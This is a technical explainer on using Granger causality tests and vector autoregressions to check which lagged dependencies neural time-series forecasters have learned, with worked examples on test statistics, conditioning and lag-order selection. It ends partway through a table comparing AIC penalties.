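# Granger causality and vector autoregression as reference answers for what time-series networks have learned

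## What are lagged dependencies and vector autoregressions?

A time series is a record of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's daily sales, the hourly temperature at a weather station, or a country's quarterly output. When several series cover the same period, the past of one often helps to predict the future of another. A lagged dependency is a predictive link between a variable's value some number of time steps ago (the lag) and the present value of another variable, or of the same one. Granger causality and vector autoregression are the standard statistical tools for finding such links. Both became widely used through economics, decades before anyone used large neural networks for forecasting.

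Researchers now also use these tools to check what a network has learned. Suppose a network forecasts tomorrow's sales well, and its software displays a map of the past inputs that were "important" for the forecast: mainly last Saturday's sales, to a lesser degree a promotion two weeks ago, and almost nothing else. Before acting on the map, you would want to know whether it is right. Nobody has a list of the true dependencies in real data, so researchers either run a classical method on the same data and compare the results, or train the network on data simulated from equations they wrote themselves. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) trained transformers (a type of network described below) to predict the next values of simulated series, scored each past input for its relevance to the prediction, and checked the high-scoring inputs against the links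 in the simulator.

Forecast accuracy is not a reliable check on the map of lagged dependencies. Neighbouring values of a series tend to resemble each other, so a model that relies on the wrong lag may forecast almost as well as one that relies on the right lag. In *When Does Forecasting Reveal Temporal Structure?*, Qian and Qian (2026) simulated 450,000 choices between candidate delays, each time picking the delay with the lowest measured forecast error. They compared the measured errors with the ideal errors that unlimited data would give. In 97,238 cases, the true delay's ideal error was lower than any other candidate's by more than twice the largest gap between measured and ideal errors. The choice was right in all of these cases, as their theorem guarantees, and wrong in 19.48% of the rest.

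### The VAR equation

Call the variable whose next value one wants to predict the target. A vector autoregression treats every variable as a target at once, and predicts each from the last $p$ values of all of them. With $d$ variables stacked in a vector $\mathbf{v}(t)$, the model is

$$\mathbf{v}(t) = \mathbf{c} + A_1\mathbf{v}(t-1) + A_2\mathbf{v}(t-2) + \dots + A_p\mathbf{v}(t-p) + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(t)$$

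and its usual name is VAR($p$). The vector $\mathbf{c}$ holds constants, each $A_k$ is a $d \times d$ matrix of coefficients, and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}(t)$ is noise, the part of the present that the past does not predict. The noise has mean zero and no correlation between one time step and another, though within a time step the noises of different variables may correlate. The entry of $A_k$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the weight that variable $j$, $k$ steps ago, has in the equation for variable $i$. So rows are targets and columns are sources, and anyone who swaps them turns every arrow round.

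The number $p$ is the lag order, the largest lag the equation includes. Not every lag up to $p$ has to matter, so a VAR(12) for monthly data could have nonzero coefficients only at lags 1 and 12.

Most of the theory assumes that the series are stationary. Imperial College London's *Strict Stationarity* gives the everyday version of this condition, which is that the mean, variance and autocovariance do not change over time (the strict version requires the whole joint distribution to stay the same). TU Delft's *Time Series Stationarity* writes the autocovariance condition as $\mathrm{Cov}(S_t, S_{t-\tau}) = c_\tau$ for every $t$, so how strongly two values vary together depends only on the distance $\tau$ between them. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives the usual direct check for a VAR with fixed coefficients. The process is stable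 if every root of $\det(I - A_1u - \dots - A_pu^p) = 0$ lies outside the unit circle. In a stable system, the effect of a shock dies away.

A series can follow a constant rule even when its statistics change. The standard example is the random walk, $Y(t) = Y(t-1) + \text{noise}$. Butler, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) point out in *One Thing Leads to Another* that it follows the same rule at every step while its variance grows without limit. They call the constancy of the rule causal stationarity. Drawing a single graph for a whole record requires this property, because such a graph assumes that each link is present at every moment.

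### A process with three variables

A small simulated process makes all this concrete, and it is simple enough to work through by hand:

$$\begin{aligned}
x(t) &= 0.5\,x(t-1) + \varepsilon_x(t)\\
y(t) &= 0.6\,x(t-2) + 0.3\,y(t-1) + \varepsilon_y(t)\\
z(t) &= 0.7\,y(t-1) + 0.2\,z(t-1) + \varepsilon_z(t)
\end{aligned}$$

The three noises are independent of each other and have variance 1. The longest lag on the right-hand side is 2, so this is a VAR(2). With the variables in the order $x, y, z$ its matrices are

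$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0&0\\0&0.3&0\\0&0.7&0.2\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0.6&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Five of the eighteen entries are nonzero. The determinant in the stability check is $(1-0.5u)(1-0.3u)(1-0.2u)$, with roots 2, 3⅓ and 5, so the process is stable.

To get a graph from the matrices, draw one arrow for each nonzero entry. *Network Granger Causality with Inherent Grouping Structure* (2012) treats the coefficient matrices as adjacency matrices, one per lag, so that a nonzero entry in row $i$, column $j$ of $A_k$ becomes an arrow from variable $j$ at time $t-k$ to variable $i$ at time $t$. Here that gives

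$$x(t-1)\to x(t),\quad x(t-2)\to y(t),\quad y(t-1)\to y(t),\quad y(t-1)\to z(t),\quad z(t-1)\to z(t)$$

This is the lag-level graph, which Butler and colleagues call the window graph. The variable-level graph, or summary graph, drops the timing. It has an arrow from one variable to another if the lag-level graph has such an arrow at any lag (*Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, 2023). For the example, this gives $x \to y \to z$, plus a loop on each variable for its dependence on its own past. Authors differ on whether to draw the loops (*Projecting infinite time series graphs to finite marginal graphs using number theory*, 2023), and that affects any count of how many links a method got right.

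Collapsing the graph loses information. Suppose a method finds that $y$ depends on $x$ one step back. The true lag is 2, so the method has the lag wrong, but its variable-level graph would still be correct. Collapsing can also create cycles. If the process had an extra term feeding $z(t-1)$ into $x(t)$, the variable-level graph would contain a cycle from $x$ to $y$ to $z$ and back to $x$, while the lag-level graph would still only run forward in time.

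There is no arrow from $x$ to $z$, but $x$ still affects $z$ indirectly. A shock to $x$ reaches $y$ two steps later and $z$ one step after that, with weight $0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.42$. The correlation between $x(t-3)$ and $z(t)$ is about 0.43, which would look like a credible link in real data. But $x$ doesn't improve a prediction of $z(t)$ that already uses $y(t-1)$ and $z(t-1)$, because $x$ affects $z$ only through $y$.

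Uematsu and Yamagata (2023), in *Discovering the Network Granger Causality in Large Vector Autoregressive Models*, describe the same distinction in terms of how far ahead one forecasts: the nonzero coefficients give the direct links, which concern the next step, and indirect effects come in at longer horizons. Substituting the equations into each other shows it for the example. The best forecast of $z$ two steps ahead is

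$$\hat z(t+2) = 0.42\,x(t-1) + 0.35\,y(t) + 0.04\,z(t)$$

and now $x$ is in it, with the largest coefficient of the three. So if a network forecasts two steps ahead and its map lights up $x$ for target $z$, that is no mistake, even though the graph above has no such arrow. Many neural forecasters do predict several steps at once, so a fair comparison has to use the same horizon on both sides.

### Where the two tools come from

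The practice of reading nonzero coefficients as links goes back to the economist Clive Granger. In *Investigating Causal Relations by Econometric Models and Cross-spectral Methods* (1969), he proposed that one series causes another if the best prediction of the second, using all available information, gets worse when the past of the first is left out. He traced the idea to a suggestion by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. No regression can include all available information, so Granger narrowed the definition to linear prediction within a stated set of series. For two series, this means that one causes the other if any of its lagged values has a nonzero coefficient in the other's equation. In the example, with all three series in the set, $x$ Granger-causes $y$ and $y$ Granger-causes $z$, but $x$ does not Granger-cause $z$.

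Christopher Sims established the VAR in economics. The large macroeconomic models of the 1970s left most variables out of most equations, and Sims (1980), in *Macroeconomics and Reality*, thought nobody could take the reasons for this seriously. He proposed explaining every variable within the system, with each depending on its own recent past and that of all the others. He fitted such a model to six quarterly series (money, output, unemployment, wages, prices and import prices) for the United States and for West Germany. With four lags, the model has $6 \times 6 \times 4 = 144$ lag coefficients. Sims recognized that this number grows with the square of the number of variables and soon becomes too large to estimate from the available data. Lütkepohl, in *Vector Autoregressive Models*, says VARs are popular because they are flexible and simple.

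### Neural forecasters and their maps

A neural forecaster is a function with many adjustable numbers that takes a window of past values and returns a forecast. Training adjusts these numbers to reduce the forecast error on historical windows. The length of the window, called the context length, roughly corresponds to the lag order of a VAR. In a transformer, the type of network that most of this work concerns, a step called attention takes weighted averages over parts of the window. Chen and Wang compare a single attention step with a VAR. Both add up contributions from past time steps, but the VAR has a separate matrix for each lag, whose entries can be positive or negative and are the same for every window. The attention weights are never negative, sum to one, and change from window to window.

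Many displays of "important" inputs are attention weights read as a dependency graph, but what the weights connect depends on the network's design. If the network treats each date as a unit, the weights form a table over dates, with no separate entries for variables. The iTransformer, which Chen and Wang also describe, treats each variable's whole history as a unit, so its weights form a table over variables, with no lags. An attribution instead scores each input by its effect on the output, which can be measured by using gradients, by propagating relevance backwards through the network, or by removing the input and seeing what changes. Wang and colleagues chose attributions over raw attention because the layers of a deep network mix their inputs so thoroughly that a large attention weight need not mean a large effect. The term "readout" covers attention weights, attributions, and any other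 procedure that turns a trained network into scores for variables and lags.

### Known structure, fitted reference, learned structure

"Temporal structure" can mean at least three things, which papers on this subject often don't distinguish. The known structure is the set of true lagged dependencies built into a simulated process, such as the five arrows above. The fitted reference is the set of dependencies that a Granger test or a VAR finds in data. The learned structure is the set of past inputs that a trained network's forecasts depend on.

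The fitted reference can differ from the known structure because noise in a finite sample can hide weak links or make absent ones seem present. It can also differ with unlimited data if the model has too few lags. For example, a VAR(1) fitted to the three-variable process is one lag short, so it omits $x(t-2)$ from the equation for $y$. Because $x(t-1)$ is correlated with $x(t-2)$, the regression gives $x(t-1)$ a coefficient of about 0.28, although the true value is zero. More data makes this estimate more precise without moving it toward zero.

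The learned structure can differ from both because of the network's design. PatchTST, a well-known transformer forecaster, predicts each series only from that series' own history. If it is trained on the example, its learned structure has no arrow from $x$ to $y$, however clear that link is in the data. Context length also limits which dependencies a network can learn. The model in *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) receives 90 days of history, so its forecasts cannot depend on last year's holiday, and a correct attribution cannot point to that holiday. The same study concludes that a high score for the promotion input shows that the model relies on that input, but not whether promotions increase sales.

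The phrase "depend on" is also ambiguous. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) defines a link in the learned structure by whether the forecast still varies with an input once all the others are known, on the kind of data the model receives. The restriction to such data matters because a network's gradients can change without changing its forecasts there. Suppose one input is always exactly twice another. Adding any multiple of (first input minus twice the second) to the network's formula then changes the gradients but no forecast on real data. All four gradient methods in that paper gave a nonzero score to an input in this position, where the definition requires zero.

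A network that learns a different structure from the fitted reference is not always wrong. Suppose $y(t)$ equals $x(t-1)^2$ plus noise, with $x$ symmetric around zero. The linear coefficient on $x(t-1)$ is then zero, so a VAR has no link to find, but a network can learn the square and correctly use it to forecast $y(t)$.

If the structure read out from a network disagrees with a fitted VAR, the VAR may have missed something, the network may rely on different inputs than the VAR does, or the readout may misdescribe the network. With simulated data, one can tell these cases apart because the true structure is known. With real data, the disagreement alone does not show which explanation is right, because the readout is only an estimate of what the network learned and the VAR is only an estimate of the dependencies in the data. *Forecasting Is Not Attribution* (2026), which studies models of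 advertising and sales, compares the model's graph with the true one on synthetic data, but treats a graph from observed data as predictive structure only, unless stronger assumptions hold.

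## What does a Granger causality test establish?

Information sets make Granger's definition precise. Write $\mathcal{I}$ for everything the forecaster considers, usually the past of all the observed series up to time $t-1$, and $\mathcal{I}_{-x}$ for the same information without the past of $x$. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, states the condition in terms of error variances. The series $x$ Granger-causes $y$ if

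$$\operatorname{var}\big[y(t)-\hat y(t\mid\mathcal I)\big] \;<\; \operatorname{var}\big[y(t)-\hat y(t\mid\mathcal I_{-x})\big]$$

where $\hat y$ is the best prediction from the information in question. The inequality concerns forecasting only. A series can satisfy it without being a cause in the everyday sense, where changing $x$ would change $y$.

"Best prediction" usually means the conditional mean, but a variable that doesn't help predict the mean can still help predict the full distribution. Chen and Wang distinguish non-causality in the mean, which requires $\mathbb{E}[y(t)\mid\mathcal I]=\mathbb{E}[y(t)\mid\mathcal I_{-x}]$, from non-causality for the whole predictive distribution, which requires the stronger condition $P(y(t)\mid\mathcal I)=P(y(t)\mid\mathcal I_{-x})$. *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience* (Barnett, Barrett and Seth, 2018) states Granger's own idea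 in essentially this stronger form.

The usual Granger test checks whether one series helps predict the mean of another. Suppose $y(t)=x(t-1)\,\varepsilon(t)$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ has mean zero and is independent of $x$. The mean of $y(t)$ is zero whatever the value of $x(t-1)$, but the likely size of $y(t)$ grows with the size of $x(t-1)$. Financial returns behave a little like this, in that turbulence in one market yesterday can help predict how far another will move today, though not in which direction. Including $x$ as an input therefore doesn't help a network trained on squared error, which estimates the mean, but it can greatly improve the predictions of a network trained to output quantiles. This makes the usual Granger test a reasonable reference for the first network but a poor one for the second.

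### The F test and the Wald test

In a VAR, the test comes down to two regressions. Risser, Ombadi and Wehner (2024), in *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution*, set them out with a third variable included. For target $y$, candidate $x$, third variable $z$ and two lags, the full regression is

$$y(t)=c+a_1y(t-1)+a_2y(t-2)+b_1z(t-1)+b_2z(t-2)+g_1x(t-1)+g_2x(t-2)+\varepsilon(t)$$

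and the restricted regression drops the two $x$ terms. The null hypothesis is $g_1=g_2=0$.

Suppose there are 200 usable observations (the first two time steps drop out because they lack a full set of lags). The sum of squared residuals is 230 for the restricted regression and 200 for the full one. Extra predictors never make the fit to the sample worse, even if they are pure noise, so the drop from 230 to 200 means nothing until one knows how large a drop useless predictors would produce. The F statistic makes that comparison. With $n=200$ observations, $k=7$ coefficients in the full regression and $q=2$ restrictions, it is

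$$F=\frac{(230-200)/q}{200/(n-k)}=\frac{15}{200/193}\approx 14.5$$

The numerator is the improvement per added coefficient, and the denominator estimates the variance of the noise. If the true coefficients on $x$ are zero, the two have the same expected value and $F$ tends to be near 1. The 5% threshold is about 3.04 in this case, and useless predictors would produce a value of 14.5 or more about once in 700,000 tests. A restricted sum of 206.3 would have been enough to reject at the 5% level.

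The Wald test needs only the full regression. It measures how far the estimated coefficients on $x$, written $\hat g$, are from zero, relative to their estimated covariance matrix $V$. The statistic is $W=\hat g^{\top}V^{-1}\hat g$. With the ordinary least-squares covariance matrix, $W$ is exactly $qF$, or about 29, compared with a 5% threshold of 5.99 from the chi-squared distribution with 2 degrees of freedom. People often prefer the Wald test because they can use a different covariance matrix when the noise variance changes over time.

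Both tests are joint, so a rejection means that at least one lag of $x$ helps, but it doesn't identify which one. A set of Granger tests therefore naturally produces a variable-level graph. Checking which lags a network has learned requires something more, such as the individual coefficients.

### How strong is the link?

A small p-value doesn't mean a strong link. The usual measure of strength comes from the econometrician John Geweke, who in 1982 took the logarithm of the ratio between the two error variances:

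$$G_{x\to y}=\ln\frac{\text{error variance without the past of }x}{\text{error variance with it}}$$

In the example, this is $\ln(230/200)\approx 0.14$. The strength is zero when $x$ doesn't improve the prediction, and it has no upper limit. The F statistic equals $\frac{n-k}{q}(e^{G}-1)$, so for a fixed strength it grows with the length of the record. With 20 observations instead of 200, the same 0.14 gives an $F$ of 0.98, which is far from significant. With 20,000 observations, a restricted sum just 0.1% larger than the full one gives an $F$ of about 10. Ranking links by p-value across datasets of different lengths is therefore a bad way to check the order of a network's attributions.

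Geweke's measure also has a reading in terms of information. Transfer entropy, which the physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced in 2000, is the reduction in uncertainty about the target that comes from adding the past of $x$:

$$T_{x\to y}=H\big(y(t)\mid\mathcal I_{-x}\big)-H\big(y(t)\mid\mathcal I\big)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that $G=2T$ when all the series are jointly Gaussian. This holds because a Gaussian variable with variance $\sigma^2$ has entropy $\tfrac12\ln(2\pi e\sigma^2)$, so subtracting one entropy from the other leaves half the logarithm of the variance ratio. In the example, $G=0.14$ gives $T=0.07$ nats, or about 0.1 bits per time step.

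Outside the Gaussian case, Granger causality and transfer entropy can disagree. Transfer entropy is zero only if adding the past of $x$ leaves the whole predictive distribution unchanged, so in principle it detects both the volatility example above and a target that depends on the square of $x$. In practice, it is much harder to estimate. Barnett and colleagues knew of no general result in 2009 for how its estimates behave when the true value is zero, and Risser and colleagues note that it needs considerably more data than a Granger test.

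Neither quantity measures how much the target responds to the source $x$. Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derived the difference for linear systems with one lag. They define the response as the squared effect of a typical fluctuation in the source on the target's next value, divided by the noise variance. For two variables, the relative increase in error variance from dropping the source (0.15 in the worked example) equals this response times $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between source and target. The factor arises because the restricted regression can partly reconstruct the missing source from whatever correlates with it, so only the part it can't reconstruct adds to the error. At a correlation of 0.9, the increase is only 19% of the response. Conditioning on further variables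 can only lower this percentage. In brain scans of 10 people, divided into 80 regions, the Granger measure fell 39.4% below the response when the regression kept only the target's own past, and 73.0% below it when the regression kept all the other regions too.

If a network has learned a VAR perfectly, its gradients are the VAR coefficients. These don't shrink when sources are correlated, but Geweke's measure does, so the gradients and Geweke's measure could rank the links differently even when both are correct.

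### Two series or all of them

So far, $z$ has been in both regressions. Leaving it out gives the bivariate test, and keeping it in gives the conditional one. The three-variable process $x\to y\to z$ shows how much can depend on this. Suppose someone records only $x$ and $z$. Substituting the equation for $y$ into the one for $z$ gives

$$z(t)=0.42\,x(t-3)+0.21\,y(t-2)+0.2\,z(t-1)+0.7\,\varepsilon_y(t-1)+\varepsilon_z(t)$$

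The 0.42 is the weight of the indirect path through $y$, as before. The remaining $y(t-2)$ again contains earlier values of $x$. Eliminating $y$ completely leaves a regression of $z$ on the past of $x$ and $z$ alone, in which the first nonzero coefficient on $x$ is 0.42 at lag 3. The coefficient falls to about 0.083 at lag 4 and 0.016 at lag 5, and keeps shrinking by a factor of five at each further lag without reaching zero. Geweke's measure from $x$ to $z$ is about 0.17, so a bivariate test with a few hundred observations and enough lags would almost certainly detect a link. When the regression also includes the past of $y$, every coefficient on $x$ is zero.

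*Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) derives a more general result for one class of Gaussian processes. Transfer entropy without conditioning finds exactly the right links on directed loops but reports many false links on directed trees. Two branches of a tree share a parent, so each can carry information about the other even when neither influences the other. *Cortico-Cardio-Respiratory Network Interactions during Anesthesia* gives the mediated case as the reason for using conditional tests on physiological signals.

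Adding a series to the regression can also make a link appear. If a shop raises its prices whenever it advertises, by just enough that the two effects on sales cancel on average, past advertising alone does not help predict sales. Adding past prices makes past advertising useful, because the regression can then distinguish weeks when the price rise was larger than usual from weeks when it was smaller.

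The bivariate test's link from $x$ to $z$ is correct as a statement about prediction from those two series alone, and a network that received only $x$ and $z$ should learn it. A network that also received $y$ should not need that link for a one-step forecast. The reference for a network should therefore be a test whose information set contains the same series as the network's input.

When the aim is to learn about the world, the choice of conditioning variables depends on the question. Risser and colleagues use the example of global warming, El Niño and extreme rainfall. If warming affects rainfall partly through El Niño, conditioning on El Niño isolates the direct effect of warming but biases an estimate of its total effect. To test whether El Niño intensifies rainfall, one has to condition on warming, because it may affect both. The data don't indicate which case applies, and Risser and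 colleagues admit that choosing the variables can be very hard and requires knowledge of the subject.

Conditioning on every available series also makes real links harder to detect. With ten series and five lags, each equation has 51 coefficients, and large conditioning sets reduce a test's power, as Elvira notes.

### Series that wander

The thresholds above assume stationary series. Many economic series have a unit root, so shocks to them never die away, as in a random walk. Regressing one such series on another tends to give a statistically significant relationship even if the two are unrelated. Risser and colleagues give the example of regressing global temperature on the number of pet dogs. Including the target's own lags, as a Granger test does, removes the crudest form of the problem. But the Wald statistic may still not follow the chi-squared distribution, and then a 5% threshold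 no longer gives a 5% false alarm rate.

The common remedy is to model the differences between consecutive steps, but this can discard useful information. Some wandering series are cointegrated, meaning that a combination of them is stationary. Wholesale and retail prices, for example, might both drift for decades while the gap between them stays within a narrow range. An unusually wide gap then helps predict how the prices will change next. Chen and Wang point out that a model with finitely many lags of the differences generally leaves out the gap, so it could miss a link that operates through it.

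Hiro Toda and Taku Yamamoto proposed a way around this in 1995. The analyst chooses the lag order $p$ as usual and decides on $m$, the largest number of times any of the series must be differenced to become stationary (usually 1). The analyst then fits a VAR with $p+m$ lags to the original, undifferenced series and runs the Wald test on the coefficients of the first $p$ lags only. With $p=2$ and $m=1$, this means fitting three lags and testing the first two. The extra lags absorb the part of the estimation error that has a nonstandard distribution, so the statistic again has a chi-squared distribution in large samples. This holds whether or not the series are cointegrated, so the analyst doesn't have to determine that first. The method requires $m$ to be no larger than $p$, and the extra coefficients reduce the test's power somewhat.

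### Ninety tests at once

Estimating a Granger causality graph requires a test for each ordered pair of series. Ten series have $10\times9=90$ ordered pairs. If no links exist, tests at the 5% level will still report 4.5 links on average, even if the tests are correlated with each other.

False links can make up a large share of the graph even when the tests find every true one. Suppose ten series form a chain with nine true links, and the tests find all nine. At the 5% level, the other 81 pairs add about four false links, so nearly a third of the 13 or so reported links are false. A network that correctly ignored those four links would score worse when compared with that graph.

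The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving $0.05/90\approx0.00056$. This keeps the chance of any false link below 5%, but discards weaker true links. In 1995, Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg suggested a milder rule, which sorts the 90 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th is at most $0.05\,k/90$, and keeps the first $k$ links. For independent tests, this holds the expected share of false links among those reported to at most 5%. That guarantee seems more useful for a reference graph, where the concern is how far one can trust the links. The worked example, with $F=14.5$, passes under either rule.

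### The dispute over bias and meaning

In 2017, Patrick Stokes and Patrick Purdon of Massachusetts General Hospital published a critique of how neuroscientists use Geweke's measure. Much of the field relies on a version that splits the measure by frequency to find the rhythms at which one brain region helps predict another. Both criticisms come from Stokes's doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data* (2015).

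Their first objection was that the estimates are either badly biased or very noisy. Standard practice fitted the full and reduced models separately, with the same number of lags. But as Gutknecht and Barnett (2019) stress in *Sampling distribution for single-regression Granger causality estimators*, the reduced model generally needs infinitely many lags even if the full one needs only a few. (The pair $x$ and $z$ above is an example, with infinitely many coefficients.) Using too few lags in the reduced model biases the estimate, and adding lags to both models makes it noisier. Stokes found spurious peaks and even negative values, which the true measure can't take.

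Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, reran the simulation 100 times. Fitting the full and reduced models separately gave strongly biased estimates with the true lag order of 3 and widely varying estimates with 20 lags. They fixed this by fitting only the full model and deriving the reduced model's errors from it. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2017), in *Solved problems and remaining challenges for Granger causality analysis in neuroscience*, got the same result from 10,000 simulated records of 500 observations each, and added that such solutions had been available for years. Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, agreed that a single fit solves the problem and regretted having missed the earlier papers. They also said that many analysts still fit the models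 separately, probably unaware of the risk.

The first criticism therefore applies to the estimation procedure, not to the measure. It mostly doesn't affect the F test described above either, because if the null hypothesis is true and the full regression has enough lags, the restricted regression omits only coefficients that are zero. The infinite tail of lags matters when a link exists and one wants to estimate its size. The single-fit estimate does need its own significance threshold, though. Gutknecht and Barnett showed that when the true value is zero, the estimate follows a weighted sum of chi-squared variables, with weights that depend on the unknown parameters, instead of the usual chi-squared distribution.

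The second criticism concerned what the measure means, and the two sides never agreed on it. Geweke's measure doesn't depend on the target's internal dynamics. Faes and colleagues confirmed this with a source that oscillates at 50 Hz and a target that resonates at 10, 30 or 50 Hz. The target behaves quite differently in the three cases, but the measure is identical. Stokes and Purdon consider this a serious defect, because neuroscientists usually want to explain the oscillation they see in the target. Barnett and colleagues replied that the measure describes the flow of information between signals, and that anyone who wants the mechanism should fit a model of it. Stokes and Purdon accepted this distinction in principle but doubted that people maintain it in practice, since those who read "information flow" tend to think of mechanisms.

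Both sides seem right about their own question. The information reading is the natural one for checking a neural forecaster, because the forecaster's task is also prediction. But the independence is another reason to use the tests to detect whether links are present, and to be careful with the sizes.

### Rejection, non-rejection and intervention

A rejection of the null hypothesis, after correction for multiple tests, is evidence that the past of $x$ improves linear prediction of the target's next value beyond what the other included series provide. It supports an arrow from $x$ to the target in the fitted reference. How strongly it does so depends on how well the model's assumptions hold, including the assumption that it has enough lags.

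A non-rejection supports a weaker conclusion than a rejection does. The link may be absent, but it may also be nonlinear, affect only the spread of the target, or be too weak to detect in a record of that length, as with the 20 observations above. A non-rejection alone therefore does not establish that the link is absent. When absence matters, the confidence interval for the coefficients is more informative than the test result, since a narrow interval around zero rules out a strong linear link.

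Neither result predicts what would happen if someone intervened. Eichler and Didelez (2012), in *Causal Reasoning in Graphical Time Series Models*, define a causal effect as the expected value of one series some steps after an intervention sets another to a chosen value. They call a Granger link only "potentially" causal. To infer a causal effect from a Granger link, they assume that the intervention affects the rest of the system only through the variable it sets, and that the observed series are enough to account for any common causes. In a linear Gaussian system that meets these conditions, the effect $h$ steps later is the chosen value times the coefficient of the variable that was set in the $h$-step forecast.

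In the three-variable process, $x$ therefore affects $z$ indirectly without a Granger link from $x$ to $z$. Setting $x(t)$ to 1 raises the expected value of $z(t+3)$ to 0.42. A Granger link can also appear without an effect. In one of Elvira's examples, breathing drives both heart rate and blood pressure, neither of which affects the other. If the data omit breathing, a Granger link may appear between the two, even though changing the heart rate would not change blood pressure.

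According to Barnett and colleagues, only perturbing a system and observing the consequences can identify its physical causes unambiguously. For example, a shop might always run its promotions in the week before a holiday. If the holiday calendar is not among the predictors, past promotions will Granger-cause sales, perhaps strongly. The shop would have to run a promotion in an ordinary week to find out what effect it has then.

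## How is the number of lags chosen, and what does the choice change?

In the Granger tests above, the number of lags was given. With real data, the analyst has to choose it. The fit to the sample is a poor guide, because every added lag shrinks the residuals whether it is useful or not. The usual solution is to penalize each extra coefficient.

### Criteria and tests

Let $\hat\Sigma_p$ be the estimated covariance matrix of the errors from a VAR with $p$ lags, $d$ variables and $n$ observations. Its determinant $|\hat\Sigma_p|$ does the job that the error variance does in a single regression. Stata's *varsoc*, the manual entry for that statistics package's lag-selection command, gives the formulas of the Akaike, Hannan-Quinn and Bayesian information criteria and of the final prediction error:

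$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{AIC}(p)&=\ln|\hat\Sigma_p|+\frac{2}{n}\,pd^2\\
\mathrm{HQ}(p)&=\ln|\hat\Sigma_p|+\frac{2\ln\ln n}{n}\,pd^2\\
\mathrm{BIC}(p)&=\ln|\hat\Sigma_p|+\frac{\ln n}{n}\,pd^2\\
\mathrm{FPE}(p)&=|\hat\Sigma_p|\left(\frac{n+dp+1}{n-dp-1}\right)^{d}
\end{aligned}$$

The number of lag coefficients is $pd^2$, so the first three criteria differ only in the penalty per coefficient. FPE estimates the size of the one-step forecast error, including the part that comes from estimating the coefficients. Its logarithm is nearly AIC plus a constant, so the two almost always select the same order. The analyst computes a criterion for every order from zero to some maximum and keeps the order with the lowest value. All the models should be fitted to the same observations. A VAR(4) loses the first four time steps, so a VAR(1) compared with it should leave them out too.

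The alternative is a sequence of likelihood-ratio tests that starts at the maximum order and works down until a test rejects. If the true coefficients at lag $p$ are all zero, the statistic $n\left(\ln|\hat\Sigma_{p-1}|-\ln|\hat\Sigma_p|\right)$ has a chi-squared distribution with $d^2$ degrees of freedom in large samples.

Stata's example uses 71 quarters of growth in West German investment, income and consumption. The p-values are 0.108 for the fourth lag, 0.855 for the third and 0.003 for the second, so the tests select two lags. AIC and FPE also select two, but BIC and Hannan-Quinn select zero. A VAR with no lags has no lag coefficients, so its graph has no arrows, and the choice of criterion in this example decides whether there is a reference graph to compare a network with.

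### Why BIC is consistent and AIC is not

A criterion is consistent if the probability that it selects the true order approaches 1 as the length of the series, $n$, grows. The penalty per coefficient is $c_n/n$, where $c_n$ is 2 for AIC, $2\ln\ln n$ for Hannan-Quinn and $\ln n$ for BIC. Gonzalo and Pitarakis (2002), in *Lag Length Estimation in Large Dimensional Systems*, give the two conditions for consistency: $c_n/n$ must go to zero and $c_n$ must go to infinity.

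The first condition rules out too few lags. If the model has too few, its log determinant stays a fixed distance above the minimum, however long the record is. A penalty that shrinks to zero eventually becomes smaller than that distance. All three criteria meet this condition.

The second condition prevents the criterion from choosing too many lags. A useless lag lowers the log determinant slightly by fitting noise, and $n$ times this drop follows a chi-squared distribution with $d^2$ degrees of freedom, whatever the size of $n$. The criterion accepts the lag if $n$ times the drop exceeds $c_nd^2$. For BIC and Hannan-Quinn, this threshold keeps rising with $n$, so the chance of accepting a useless lag shrinks to zero. For AIC, the threshold stays at $2d^2$, so some chance of accepting one remains however large $n$ gets.

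In large samples, the chance that AIC prefers a model with one lag too many to the correct model depends on the number of variables. For a single series, it is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 1 degree of freedom exceeds 2, or about 16%. For three series, it is the probability that a chi-squared variable with 9 degrees of freedom exceeds 18, or 3.5%. AIC's reputation for choosing too many lags therefore comes mainly from systems with few variables. Hellstern and Shojaie (2025) found the same pattern in simulations in *Order Selection in Vector Autoregression by Mean Square Information Criterion*. For a single series with two lags, AIC chose the correct number about 60% of the time at 2,000 observations and did hardly better at 5,000. For ten series with three lags, it was almost always correct from 2,000 observations on.

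When the record is short and there are many series, AIC can select too many lags, because with many coefficients per equation the residuals shrink much more than the chi-squared approximation predicts. Gonzalo and Pitarakis calculated that with ten variables, a true order of 1 and a maximum of 7, AIC is lower on average at the true order than at the maximum only with more than 140 observations. The threshold is 104 for Hannan-Quinn and 90 for BIC. If AIC selects the longest order allowed, it is worth checking whether the record is too short before concluding that the series have a long memory.

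### The three-variable process again

The process from the first section has a true order of 2. A VAR(1) is correct for $x$ and $z$, but its equation for $y$ omits $x(t-2)$. The predictors $x(t-1)$, $y(t-1)$ and $z(t-1)$ leave a variance of 0.93 in $x(t-2)$ unexplained, so the error variance for $y$ is $1+0.6^2\times0.93\approx1.335$ instead of 1. The error variances for $x$ and $z$ are still 1 and the errors are uncorrelated, so the determinant of the error covariance matrix is also 1.335. Adding the second lag lowers the logarithm of this determinant by $\ln 1.335\approx0.29$.

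In a sample, the drop is larger by about $9/n$, because the nine new coefficients also fit some noise. Here is how it compares with the price of those nine coefficients:

| | $n=60$ | $n=200$ |
|---|---|---|
| Expected drop in log determinant | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| AIC penalty | 0.30 | 0.09 |
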